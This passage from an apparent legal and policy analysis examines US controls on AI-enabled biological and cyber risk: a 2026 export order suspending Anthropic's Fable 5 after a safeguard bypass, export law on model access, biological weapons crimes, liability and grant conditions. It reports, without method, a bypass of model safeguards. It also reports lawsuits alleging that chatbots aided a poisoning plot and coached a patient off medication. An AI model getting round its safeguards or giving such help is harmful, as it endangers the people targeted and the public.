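The first-hand statements all indicate that the order was about cybersecurity. On the day of the order, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and find software vulnerabilities. On 30 June Anthropic added that the method came from researchers at Amazon, and that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, defended the order by saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

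Some accounts nevertheless describe the order as a biosecurity measure. The confusion may come from early reports about which safeguards were involved. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive*, a weak source that relays an Axios report, described a bypass of filters that covered cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. A method that defeated all those filters would also have been a biosecurity problem. Anthropic said the reported method was narrow and that no tester had found one that worked broadly. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Sacks, who was arguing against the company, also described it as a cyber problem.

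### The arguments over the order

Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said that Anthropic refused and that the order was a last resort. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites press reports that the National Security Agency had verified the bypass, and that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to the model. The article describes the report about the China-linked group as curious, because the government would plausibly have told Anthropic about such a breach and the company's statement did not mention one.

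*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's broader argument for using export law, which is that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself called that month for the government to have the power to block releases.

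Anthropic called the order disproportionate. It said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that one narrow bypass did not justify withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Applying the same standard to everyone, it argued, would halt nearly all new releases. When the company later tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

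The comparison with other models is Anthropic's best argument, if its tests are accurate. Removing one of several products that can do the same thing does little to keep the capability from a foreign intelligence service. The government could reply that Fable 5 had much stronger hacking abilities behind the same safeguards, so even a minor bypass was a warning. But that concern would more easily justify urgent testing than a worldwide ban with no published evidence.

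Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other models had the same capability and whether Commerce had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first. In their letter, published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technology. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

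Some observers suspected a political motive because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic after designating it a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber capabilities. These facts make the lack of published criteria harder to defend, though they don't prove that the security concern was false.

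### Is using a model an export?

The order is legally weak because a person who uses a model online does not receive the model. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them directly.

A model's answers might also count as technology. If an answer contained information necessary to develop a controlled item, sending it to a foreign user could be an export. This theory would be particularly useful in biology because the Commerce Control List already covers unpublished know-how for producing listed pathogens. However, the Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick's letter restricted the two models without identifying any kind of answer or any controlled item the answers could help develop.

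The remaining question is whether access to the running model counts as a deemed export. For a deemed export, the company has to "release" technology or source code, and BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could argue that access amounts to release because of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. The essay counters with an analogy to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed export rule excludes object code even though skilled people can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

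The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as evidence that existing law does not clearly cover such access, though legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency already claims. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote that the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all.

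The Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia under emergency economic powers, but similar sanctions on access to AI models could face a legal obstacle. The statute that grants those powers bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

The objections to the ban on ordinary online access look stronger than the government's case for it, but no court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June and argued that the order exceeded the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the order. Anthropic complied within hours, which is understandable given the penalties, so the letter's doubtful legality did not reduce its practical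 effect.

### How the order ended

Commerce first relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, it allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The permission covered foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

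On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Lutnick said on X that Commerce had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

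The removal came with conditions. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), relaying Reuters, lists three things that Anthropic agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models
- work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
- tell the government about malicious activity.

Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*. The law firm, which represented Legion, notes that the detailed terms remain undisclosed. But Anthropic says it promised government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before broad release.

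These commitments fall between a voluntary agreement and a binding rule. Anthropic does not appear to face a fine for breaking them, but it could again lose the right to serve foreign users. Biology probably counts as an area relevant to national security, so the promise of early access could lead to government tests for biological risk. The published terms do not set a biological test or define what result would delay a release.

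### What the order means for biology

The case shows that the federal government can take a deployed model off the market in one evening, without a hearing, a published standard or a vote in Congress. It can also influence companies that have not received a letter. In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at the White House's request, though the company said this should not become the long-term practice.

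BIS could send a similar letter about biological risk, because the regulations let it require a licence for a particular export if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will use the item for a biological weapon. That provision applies worldwide, so it would fit a worldwide order better than a rule on military intelligence in certain countries would. It would still be unclear whether online access is an export. BIS could try to avoid that question by using its power over US persons' activities, which also allows is-informed notices. In 2022 it used that power to stop US persons from supporting advanced chip-making in China.

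BIS's power to issue is-informed letters is discretionary, and it does not tell developers what to do until they receive one. It sets no required tests, capability thresholds or minimum safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic sharply reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked, and no published term of the June letters prevented this. Outsiders may also be unable to tell how often BIS uses the power, because the letters are private and a BIS regulation keeps information about licence applications confidential unless a senior official approves its release. No letter restricting an AI model on biological grounds appears to have become public.

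As of 4 December 2026, Commerce does not appear to have reimposed the June order. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the order as revoked.

### Laboratory equipment and DNA synthesis

The standing controls mostly cover equipment. In January 2025, BIS added two kinds of advanced laboratory machine to the Commerce Control List through an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. One is the high-parameter flow cytometer, which passes cells one at a time through lasers and measures many features of each cell. The other is a type of mass spectrometer designed to analyse proteins without first cutting them into pieces. The rule requires a licence to export these machines to certain countries, including China. It also covers the technology for developing and producing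 them.

BIS adopted the rule partly because of AI. It said these machines produce large amounts of high-quality biological data, which developers can use to train AI models and biological design tools. The uses that concerned it included enhancing soldiers' performance, linking brains to machines, making new materials and possibly developing biological weapons. The reasoning fits Epoch AI's view that data limits biological models more than computing power does.

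The rule restricts a source of training data on grounds that include biological weapons, so it comes closer than most export rules to being an AI biosecurity control. But the licence requirement applies to those who export the machines. An American developer can buy the same machines in the United States, train any model on the data they produce and release it. The rule also does not stop a foreign laboratory from using public datasets, machines it already owns or equipment from a supplier outside US jurisdiction. It may slow a rival's data collection, but it fails the second question of the test because it does not bind anyone as a builder, supplier or user of an AI model.

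The controls on DNA synthesis equipment are older than those on AI models and relate more directly to pathogens. They cover automated machines designed to make continuous stretches of DNA or RNA longer than 1,500 bases in a single run, with error rates below 5%. Exporters need a licence to send one to most countries outside the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate controls on chemical and biological exports.

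In October 2021 BIS added an entry for software that is designed for these controlled synthesizers and can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. The entry probably does not cover a biological AI model such as Evo 2, which can compose a genome but runs independently of any synthesizer. If a manufacturer built a similar model into a controlled machine's operating software, the combined program would probably need a licence.

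### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly had an export control on AI models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also added the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the Commerce Control List. It excluded any model trained with less compute than the most powerful model with published weights.

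The rule did not depend on what a model could do in biology. Evo 2 would have been exempt both because its weights are public and because its training used about a forty-fifth of the threshold of 10^26 operations. A closed model trained only on pathogen data would also have been exempt if it stayed below that threshold.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to begin complying, Commerce announced that it planned to rescind the rule. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) reports that BIS said it would not enforce the rule and would issue a replacement. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule. BIS normally has to publish a notice in the Federal Register to do that, and it does not appear to have published one. The entry on model weights may therefore still be in the regulations, although Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both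 describe the rule as rescinded.

The control is not operating in practice. A company that exported weights because it relied on the announcement would have a strong argument that punishing it was unfair. BIS could reverse its position on future exports, but it would have to tell companies clearly first, and the rule would still not be a biological standard.

### Example: a model offered as a service and then published

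Suppose an American company develops a model that designs proteins, and a university laboratory in Brazil wants to use it. The model is not on the Commerce Control List, and the laboratory is not a restricted party.

The company first sells access to the model through a website. The weights stay in the United States, the laboratory sends a description of the protein it wants, and the model returns a sequence. On the traditional view, the company has provided a service and has not exported the model. But the sequence goes abroad, so it could be an export of technology. A design for a laundry enzyme would not need a licence, but unpublished instructions for producing a listed toxin probably would. If the company learned that the laboratory was working on a weapon, it would need a licence to provide any further service.

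If the company sends the laboratory a private copy of the weights, that is clearly an export, but an unlisted item generally does not need a licence for Brazil. BIS could require one by letter. Once the laboratory has the copy, the company can no longer filter its requests or close its account.

Finally, the company posts the weights on a public website for anyone to download and share. The regulations do not cover published technology and software, meaning those available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Later downloads in Brazil, China or anywhere else are therefore not controlled exports. BIS could not use a letter to retrieve the copies that people already have.

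The exclusion for published weights creates an awkward incentive because it leaves more cautious companies with more legal duties. A company that vets each person who downloads its model and forbids them to pass it on has not published the weights, so export controls still apply. They would not apply if the company released the same weights to everyone.

BIS might try to intervene before the weights go online. The company would argue that the regulations allow it to publish and that a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it happens. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court that covers California accepted a similar argument about encryption source code. That decision lost its force when the full court agreed to rehear the case, and the full court never ruled on it. Courts have not settled whether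 model weights are speech. BIS could also narrow the exclusion by regulation, as it has done for some encryption software and for files used to 3D-print guns.

Some controls would still apply after publication. The company's staff still could not knowingly help a foreign user turn the model's designs into a weapon. An American manufacturer would also need a licence to send the Brazilian laboratory a controlled DNA synthesizer, since Brazil is outside the Australia Group. But the laboratory would not need a US export licence to run the model, remove any safeguards or train it further on pathogen data.

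## Biological weapons crimes, select agent rules and civil liability

Federal law has specifically punished people who make biological weapons since 1990 and also controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens. These laws apply to someone who uses an AI model to seek a weapon. They rarely apply to the model's developer, because the crimes require knowledge or intent and the pathogen rules cover physical material. Victims of an attack could also sue the developer for damages, but no court appears to have decided such a case involving biology.

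### The main federal crimes

Congress enacted Section 175 of the federal criminal code, the basic prohibition on biological weapons, to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, prohibits anyone from knowingly developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring, acquiring or possessing a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". That phrase covers any purpose that is not peaceful, so a prosecutor does not have to identify a target. The section also prohibits attempts, threats and conspiracies to do any of this, and knowingly assisting "a foreign state or any organization" to do so.

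The related crimes differ mainly in what the accused must know or intend:

| Section | Conduct | Mental element | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175(a) | Making, acquiring or holding a biological weapon, or helping a state or organization do so | Acts knowingly, for a purpose that is not peaceful | Life |
| 175(b) | Possessing an agent or toxin that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knows of the possession | 10 years |
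| 175b | Possessing a select agent as a "restricted person", such as a convicted felon | Acts knowingly | 10 years |
| 175b | Possessing a select agent without registration, or transferring one to someone unregistered | Possesses knowingly; for a transfer, knows or has reasonable cause to believe the recipient is unregistered | 5 years |
| 842(p) | Teaching or distributing weapon-making information | Intends its use in a federal crime of violence, or knows the recipient intends that | 20 years |
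| 2339A | Giving material support for listed terrorism crimes | Knows or intends that the support will serve such a crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| 2339B | Giving material support to a designated foreign terrorist organization | Knows of the designation or of the group's terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

Prosecutors have used these laws, including against a woman who mailed the toxin ricin to the president in 2020. She pleaded guilty to biological weapons charges, and the Justice Department said her plea agreements called for 262 months (nearly 22 years) in prison.

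### Why the law reaches users more easily than developers

Section 175 does not mention tools, so it applies in the same way whether a would-be attacker learned from a textbook or a chatbot. Prosecutors may be able to use the chat log as evidence of what the user wanted the material for. Asking questions is probably not enough for an attempt, which requires a substantial step towards the crime, but ordering equipment for the plan might be.

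A developer that holds only model weights does not possess a biological agent or toxin. The code defines agents as microorganisms, infectious substances and their components, and toxins as poisonous material or molecules. The prosecution would therefore have to show that the company knowingly assisted a weapons project, or that it aided and abetted the user, which generally requires an intention to help the crime succeed.

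Knowing that some unidentified customer may misuse a product is not normally enough to establish liability for assisting that misuse. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued three social media companies for aiding and abetting it. The companies knew that the group used their platforms, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim because offering everyone the same service and failing to remove some bad users was not conscious participation in the attack. The case was civil, but the Court drew on criminal law. The developer of a general-purpose AI model could make the same argument.

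If a developer's analyst reads a conversation in which a group describes its weapon, and the developer keeps the account open, a prosecutor could argue that the developer is knowingly assisting an organization. The developer cannot avoid this by deliberately looking away. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated a defendant as having knowledge if it believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. But a company that never built a monitoring system may have no such belief about any user, so a company that monitors its users can be more exposed to prosecution than one that does not.

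Like the export rule on helping weapons programmes, these crimes therefore pass the six-question test only when a supplier knows what a particular user is doing, and they require no testing.

### The crime of teaching weapon-making

Section 842(p) is the closest thing in federal law to a ban on weapon instructions. It grew out of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Within hours of the attack, a recipe for a similar bomb was on the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). Congress passed the section in 1999, and PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842* shows it is still in the code. It covers information on making or using weapons of mass destruction, which include any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin. It applies to "any person," including a company.

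The final wording protects developers more than an early draft would have. The Senate's 1995 version, which concerned explosives, applied to anyone who knew that the information "will be used" for a crime. A prosecutor could have argued that a company with hundreds of millions of users knew somebody would eventually misuse an answer. The enacted version requires that the person sharing the information either intend it to be used for a violent crime or know that a specific recipient intends to use it for one.

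A model's answer might count as information that the company distributes, but the company would be liable only if it also had the required state of mind. If a user tells a chatbot about a planned attack and no employee sees the conversation, it is unclear whether the company "knows" of the plan. No court appears to have decided whether a company knows what its model has processed.

The phrase "federal crime of violence" is another difficulty. In 2003 the Congressional Research Service relied on a two-part definition, but in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) the Supreme Court held the broader part unconstitutionally vague. Under the remaining part, the use, attempted use or threatened use of force must be an element of the crime. The crime of possessing a biological weapon has no such element, so a prosecutor would probably need evidence that the recipient planned to use one. The Court explained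 in *United States v. Castleman* (2014) that poisoning can count as force.

Material support covers more than instruction, including money, equipment, services, training and expert advice. Under section 2339A, the supporter must know or intend that the support will help with a listed crime, and the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004) includes biological weapons offences among those crimes. Section 2339B requires no link to an attack, so a company that knowingly sold model access to a designated foreign terrorist organization could violate it even if the group used the model only to translate leaflets. But a company that does not know who its customer is lacks the required knowledge, and the statute does not directly require it to check.

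### First Amendment limits on weapon information

Congress could not easily remove the intent and knowledge requirements, because the First Amendment protects much dangerous information. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy of crime only if it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. A technical guide that sits online until someone reads it seldom meets that test. The Justice Department advised Congress in 1997 that the government generally may not punish people for sharing truthful information they obtained lawfully, even if its use would be dangerous.

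Courts allow people to be punished for giving instructions that form part of a crime. The Congressional Research Service cites decisions against people who coached clients through tax fraud, gave directions for making illegal drugs, and taught a group to build bombs for an expected riot. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals.

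An AI developer would almost never concede that. Most large developers forbid weapons work in their terms of use and try to filter it out, which is evidence that they intend the opposite. A company that advertised an unfiltered virology model to would-be attackers would be much closer to the defendant in *Paladin*.

A law that banned the use of models to generate explanations of how to produce certain pathogens, whatever the developer's intent, would restrict information because of its content. The government would probably have to show that the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing mass casualties is a compelling interest, but narrow tailoring would be harder to show, especially if university textbooks contained the same facts.

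A court might go as far as blocking publication, as a federal judge temporarily did in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when a magazine planned to publish an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. The judge relied partly on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats much nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment of its creation, and biology has no equivalent statute.

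Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that scholars also disagree about whether a model's output is speech. If courts treat the design and release of a commercial model as conduct, the government will have more freedom to regulate it.

### How the Select Agent Program works

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program. Its list contains several dozen pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax, that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The agencies must review the list at least every two years.

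A laboratory that wants to hold a select agent must go through several steps:

1. It registers with one of the agencies, appoints a responsible official, writes safety and security plans, and accepts inspections.
2. The FBI checks each person who will have access. The U.S. Code bars people under felony indictment, fugitives, unlawful drug users and nationals of countries that sponsor terrorism, among others.
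3. The laboratory obtains approval before it receives an agent from another laboratory.
4. It gets separate approval for restricted experiments, which include making certain agents resistant to the drugs that doctors use against them.

The agencies can suspend or revoke a registration. The statute also allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, before inflation adjustments. Section 175b adds the prison terms in the table above.

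Criminal liability depends closely on the select agent list. In 2018, a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a charge against a man accused of possessing ricin without registration, because section 175b cited the wrong sections of the regulations and did not cover the part of the list that included ricin. A 2019 congressional committee report accompanied a bill to correct the error, and Congress then changed the statute to refer to the regulations as a whole.

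### Why a digital design falls outside the program

The select agent program applies to physical material, including the listed agents and some of their genetic material, such as nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. Someone who synthesised the complete genome of such a virus might therefore need to register before growing any virus from it, but holding the same sequence in a computer file doesn't require registration. The program also doesn't cover training a model on the genomes of select agents or using the model to generate a new genome.

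A newly made pathogen may also not be on the select agent list. The agencies can add agents, as they did in 2021 with certain laboratory-made hybrids of two coronaviruses, but they have to identify a danger first. Section 175 doesn't have this gap because it covers any biological agent held for use as a weapon. Section 175c, a separate ban on the smallpox virus, partly avoids the gap by covering derivatives that share more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence, so each variant doesn't have to be listed.

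The select agent program can still bind an AI company that works with real pathogens. A developer testing its model's advice by growing a listed virus would need a registered laboratory. So would the operator of an automated laboratory that carried out an AI agent's instructions with a select agent. In both cases the duty would come from possessing the select agent, and the company could release the model without the program's approval.

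These gaps matter because no overarching federal biosecurity law has enforceable penalties beyond this program, as the Congressional Research Service found in November 2026. Section 175 punishes people who make biological weapons but sets no operating rules for ordinary laboratories. A privately funded laboratory that works on an unlisted pathogen for peaceful reasons follows a mix of other laws, guidance and its own rules. Federal funding conditions, including those on gain-of-function research, add duties only for institutions that accept them.

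### Suing a developer after an attack

Victims do not have to prove a crime to recover damages, and they would usually sue under state tort law. In a negligence case, they must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused their injuries. In a product liability case, they could argue that the model had a defective design or inadequate warnings.

The nearest precedent for a duty is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax letters of 2001. The widow of Robert Stevens, a Florida photo editor who died after inhaling anthrax, sued the federal government and a private laboratory for failing to secure the bacterium. Florida's highest court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to guard the material against theft and misuse. An AI developer whose own tests show that a model gives substantial help with pathogens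 might face a similar argument. The developer could answer that it released information and never held anything infectious.

Causation may be harder to prove. The plaintiffs must show that the attack would probably not have succeeded without the model. Hong and colleagues estimated from their 2025 laboratory trial that access to language models multiplied novices' success on a typical task by about 1.4. If that figure applied to an attack, the chance that the model made the difference would be:

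(1.4 − 1) / 1.4 ≈ 29%

The usual standard is more than 50%, which would require the model to have more than doubled the chance of success. The estimate is very uncertain and covers single tasks, so a court would not apply it mechanically. Detailed chat logs could be much better evidence, for example if they showed that the attacker repeatedly failed until the model identified the mistake.

Even then, the developer would argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the maker of fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing, partly because the bombers' intentional crime was a separate cause that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen. AI developers may find it harder to argue that an attack was unforeseeable, because they publish assessments of whether their models could help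 someone make a biological weapon.

The last obstacle to civil liability is that a developer may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a company with $2 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. But the company can lose at most $2 billion, so its own expected loss is only $2 million. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore give it reason to spend only a fiftieth as much on prevention as the risk justifies. The problem could be worse for biological AI models, because many come from universities or small teams.

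### What courts have decided so far

No court has directly decided these questions, but courts are considering the main arguments in cases about other harms. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including product liability claims about the app's design. The judge declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

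The suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University are closer to the case of an attack by a third party. The gunman killed two people and injured six after consulting ChatGPT. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later added that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). By 25 November, it had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). As of 4 December, the court did not appear to have ruled on that request.

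Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is also investigating whether OpenAI committed a crime. State law treats people who aid or counsel a crime as principals, according to Fox Business' *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage violence. WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that in September Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid crimes. That may mean he doubts existing law goes far enough.

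A poisoning case is closer to biology. James Gates sued OpenAI in November, alleging that ChatGPT had advised his wife on substances, doses and ways to hide the attempt on his life, according to CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* (2026). His claims include negligent design and failure to warn. The allegations are unproven, but the logs could provide causal evidence that general studies cannot if they match the complaint.

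Developers have also tried to invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues consider this defence especially weak for a biological design tool, because the tool generates a new sequence rather than passing on someone else's. That seems right for an original design, but a developer whose chatbot quotes a published paper might have a better argument.

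### A safety framework as evidence

Plaintiffs in these lawsuits could use the frameworks that California requires as evidence, even though only the attorney general can seek the statutory penalty. For example, if a developer promised to suspend users who seek biological weapons but left such a user's account active, a plaintiff could cite the promise to show that the company recognised the danger and knew of a practical precaution. A company's own policy does not set the legal standard of care, but a jury can consider it.

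California also presumes negligence when someone violates a statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. A victim could argue that a developer violates SB 53 by breaking its own framework, and that this triggers the presumption. No court appears to have decided this, and the victim would still have to connect the specific broken commitment to the attack.

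A developer that keeps all its promises could still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few others in the industry did. A court could similarly find that a developer's framework was too weak, or that the whole industry tested too little.

The family of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, is suing OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT coached her off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family's lawyers cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for model behavior, which set a firmer limit on copyright than on medical advice. They argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build a stronger safeguard. A plaintiff in a biological case could make the same comparison using a developer's published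 rules, so developers have another reason to keep their public promises vague.

### Example: one attack under all three bodies of law

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is a vaccine researcher and uses it to design a variant of a listed virus. The developer's monitoring system flags the conversation. The developer states in its framework that an analyst will review such flags within a day, but nobody reviews this one. The man has the genetic material made, produces the virus and infects 60 people, some of whom die.

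The man commits a federal crime well before anyone falls ill. His design work alone might only be preparation, but once he takes a substantial step towards making the virus as a weapon, he can face life in prison under section 175. The developer probably commits no crime, because an unread flag does not show that anyone knew the man's purpose. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case against the developer if an analyst had read the conversation, recognised the plan and left the account open.

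The select agent rules do not apply while the design exists only as a file. They may apply once he obtains genetic material that can produce the listed virus, in which case possessing it without registration is a second crime. If his variant falls outside the list, that charge fails, but section 175 still applies. The developer has no duty under these rules at any stage.

The victims can sue the developer for negligence. The ignored flag is good evidence of a breach, but the company will argue that the man lied about his work, that he could have succeeded without the model, and that his crime was the real cause. California could separately seek up to $1 million for a violation of the framework if the company is a large frontier developer.

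### Is liability itself a control?

Supporters of liability can fairly argue that it influences developers before an attack. A company that fears a ruinous judgment has a reason to test its models, buy insurance and limit risky versions to vetted users. Liability can also adapt faster than a statute, because a jury weighs the precautions available at the time without waiting for a legislature to update a list.

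Lawmakers could strengthen that pressure. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a negligence model based on SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, under which a developer that skipped required testing would be presumed to have acted carelessly. The bill's final text seems to have been milder, treating the quality of a developer's safety plan and whether the developer followed it as relevant but not conclusive. A stricter option is strict liability, modeled on the old rule that the owner of a wild animal, such as a tiger, must pay for the harm it causes however securely it was caged. Its supporters say that AI models are also unpredictable and that external safeguards cannot remove the danger. The comparison is imperfect because a tiger can cause harm without a criminal directing it, and strict liability would not ensure compensation from a developer that cannot pay.

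Tort law has legal force and can reach both AI and biological risk, but it fails the fourth question of the test because it does not require a particular evaluation or safeguard. A developer that takes a reckless risk owes nothing in tort if no one is hurt. The Belfer Center paper concludes that liability should not be the main way to prevent biological harm, and favors safety standards before release, with lawsuits as an additional protection.

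A court order could go further than damages. On 28 September 2026, Uthmeier asked a judge to temporarily halt OpenAI's development of new models until the company had additional safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The request is part of a lawsuit that Florida filed on 1 June (WFSU, 2026, *Florida's Attorney General wants to stop OpenAI development*). Such an injunction would legally bind an AI developer, and it would count as a biosecurity control if the required measures addressed biological risk. No ruling on the request appears to be public.

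## Conditions on federal research funding and procurement

The federal government can attach conditions to its funding that it has no general power to impose on everyone. A laboratory that takes a federal grant accepts limits on how it may modify pathogens, and it will soon have to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers. But no general grant term or purchasing rule appears to require anyone to test whether an AI model could help someone cause biological harm. The research rules affect models more narrowly, by barring funding for computational work that involves certain foreign institutions and by letting reviewers put security conditions on individual projects.

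### How a term attached to federal money binds

A university usually certifies in its grant application that it meets certain conditions. It accepts the remaining terms when it signs the award or first draws on the money, and it must keep records that the agency can audit. If the university breaks a term, the agency can withhold payments or end the award. In serious cases, after giving the university notice and a chance to respond, the agency can debar it, which excludes it from awards across the government, normally for up to three years.

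A false certification can cost a grantee much more than the grant. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can bring the case and keep a share of the money recovered, so a junior researcher who knows a certification was false has a financial reason to report it.

In *Feldman v. van Gorp* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York treated all of the affected payments as the government's loss because the applicants had misdescribed a training programme. Under that approach, a false biosecurity certification for a $2 million grant could cost $6 million, six times the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

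All of these consequences depend on taking the money. A company that wants no federal grants or contracts can ignore the terms.

### Executive Order 14292 and the July 2026 policy

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), on 5 May 2025. The order directed agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It defines this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment, and that could have significant consequences for society.

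Section 7 of the order tells agencies to include four terms in every life sciences grant and research contract:

- The recipient agrees that complying with the order is material to the government's decision to pay.
- The recipient certifies that it does not take part in risky research abroad that violates the order.
- A violation by a researcher may count as a violation by the researcher's employer.
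- A violator may lose its current funding at once, and its eligibility for life sciences grants for up to five years.

The first term is meant to help the government sue under the False Claims Act, which covers only false statements that are material to payment. But the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that the government cannot make a requirement material just by labelling it so. If an agency knows about a violation and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material.

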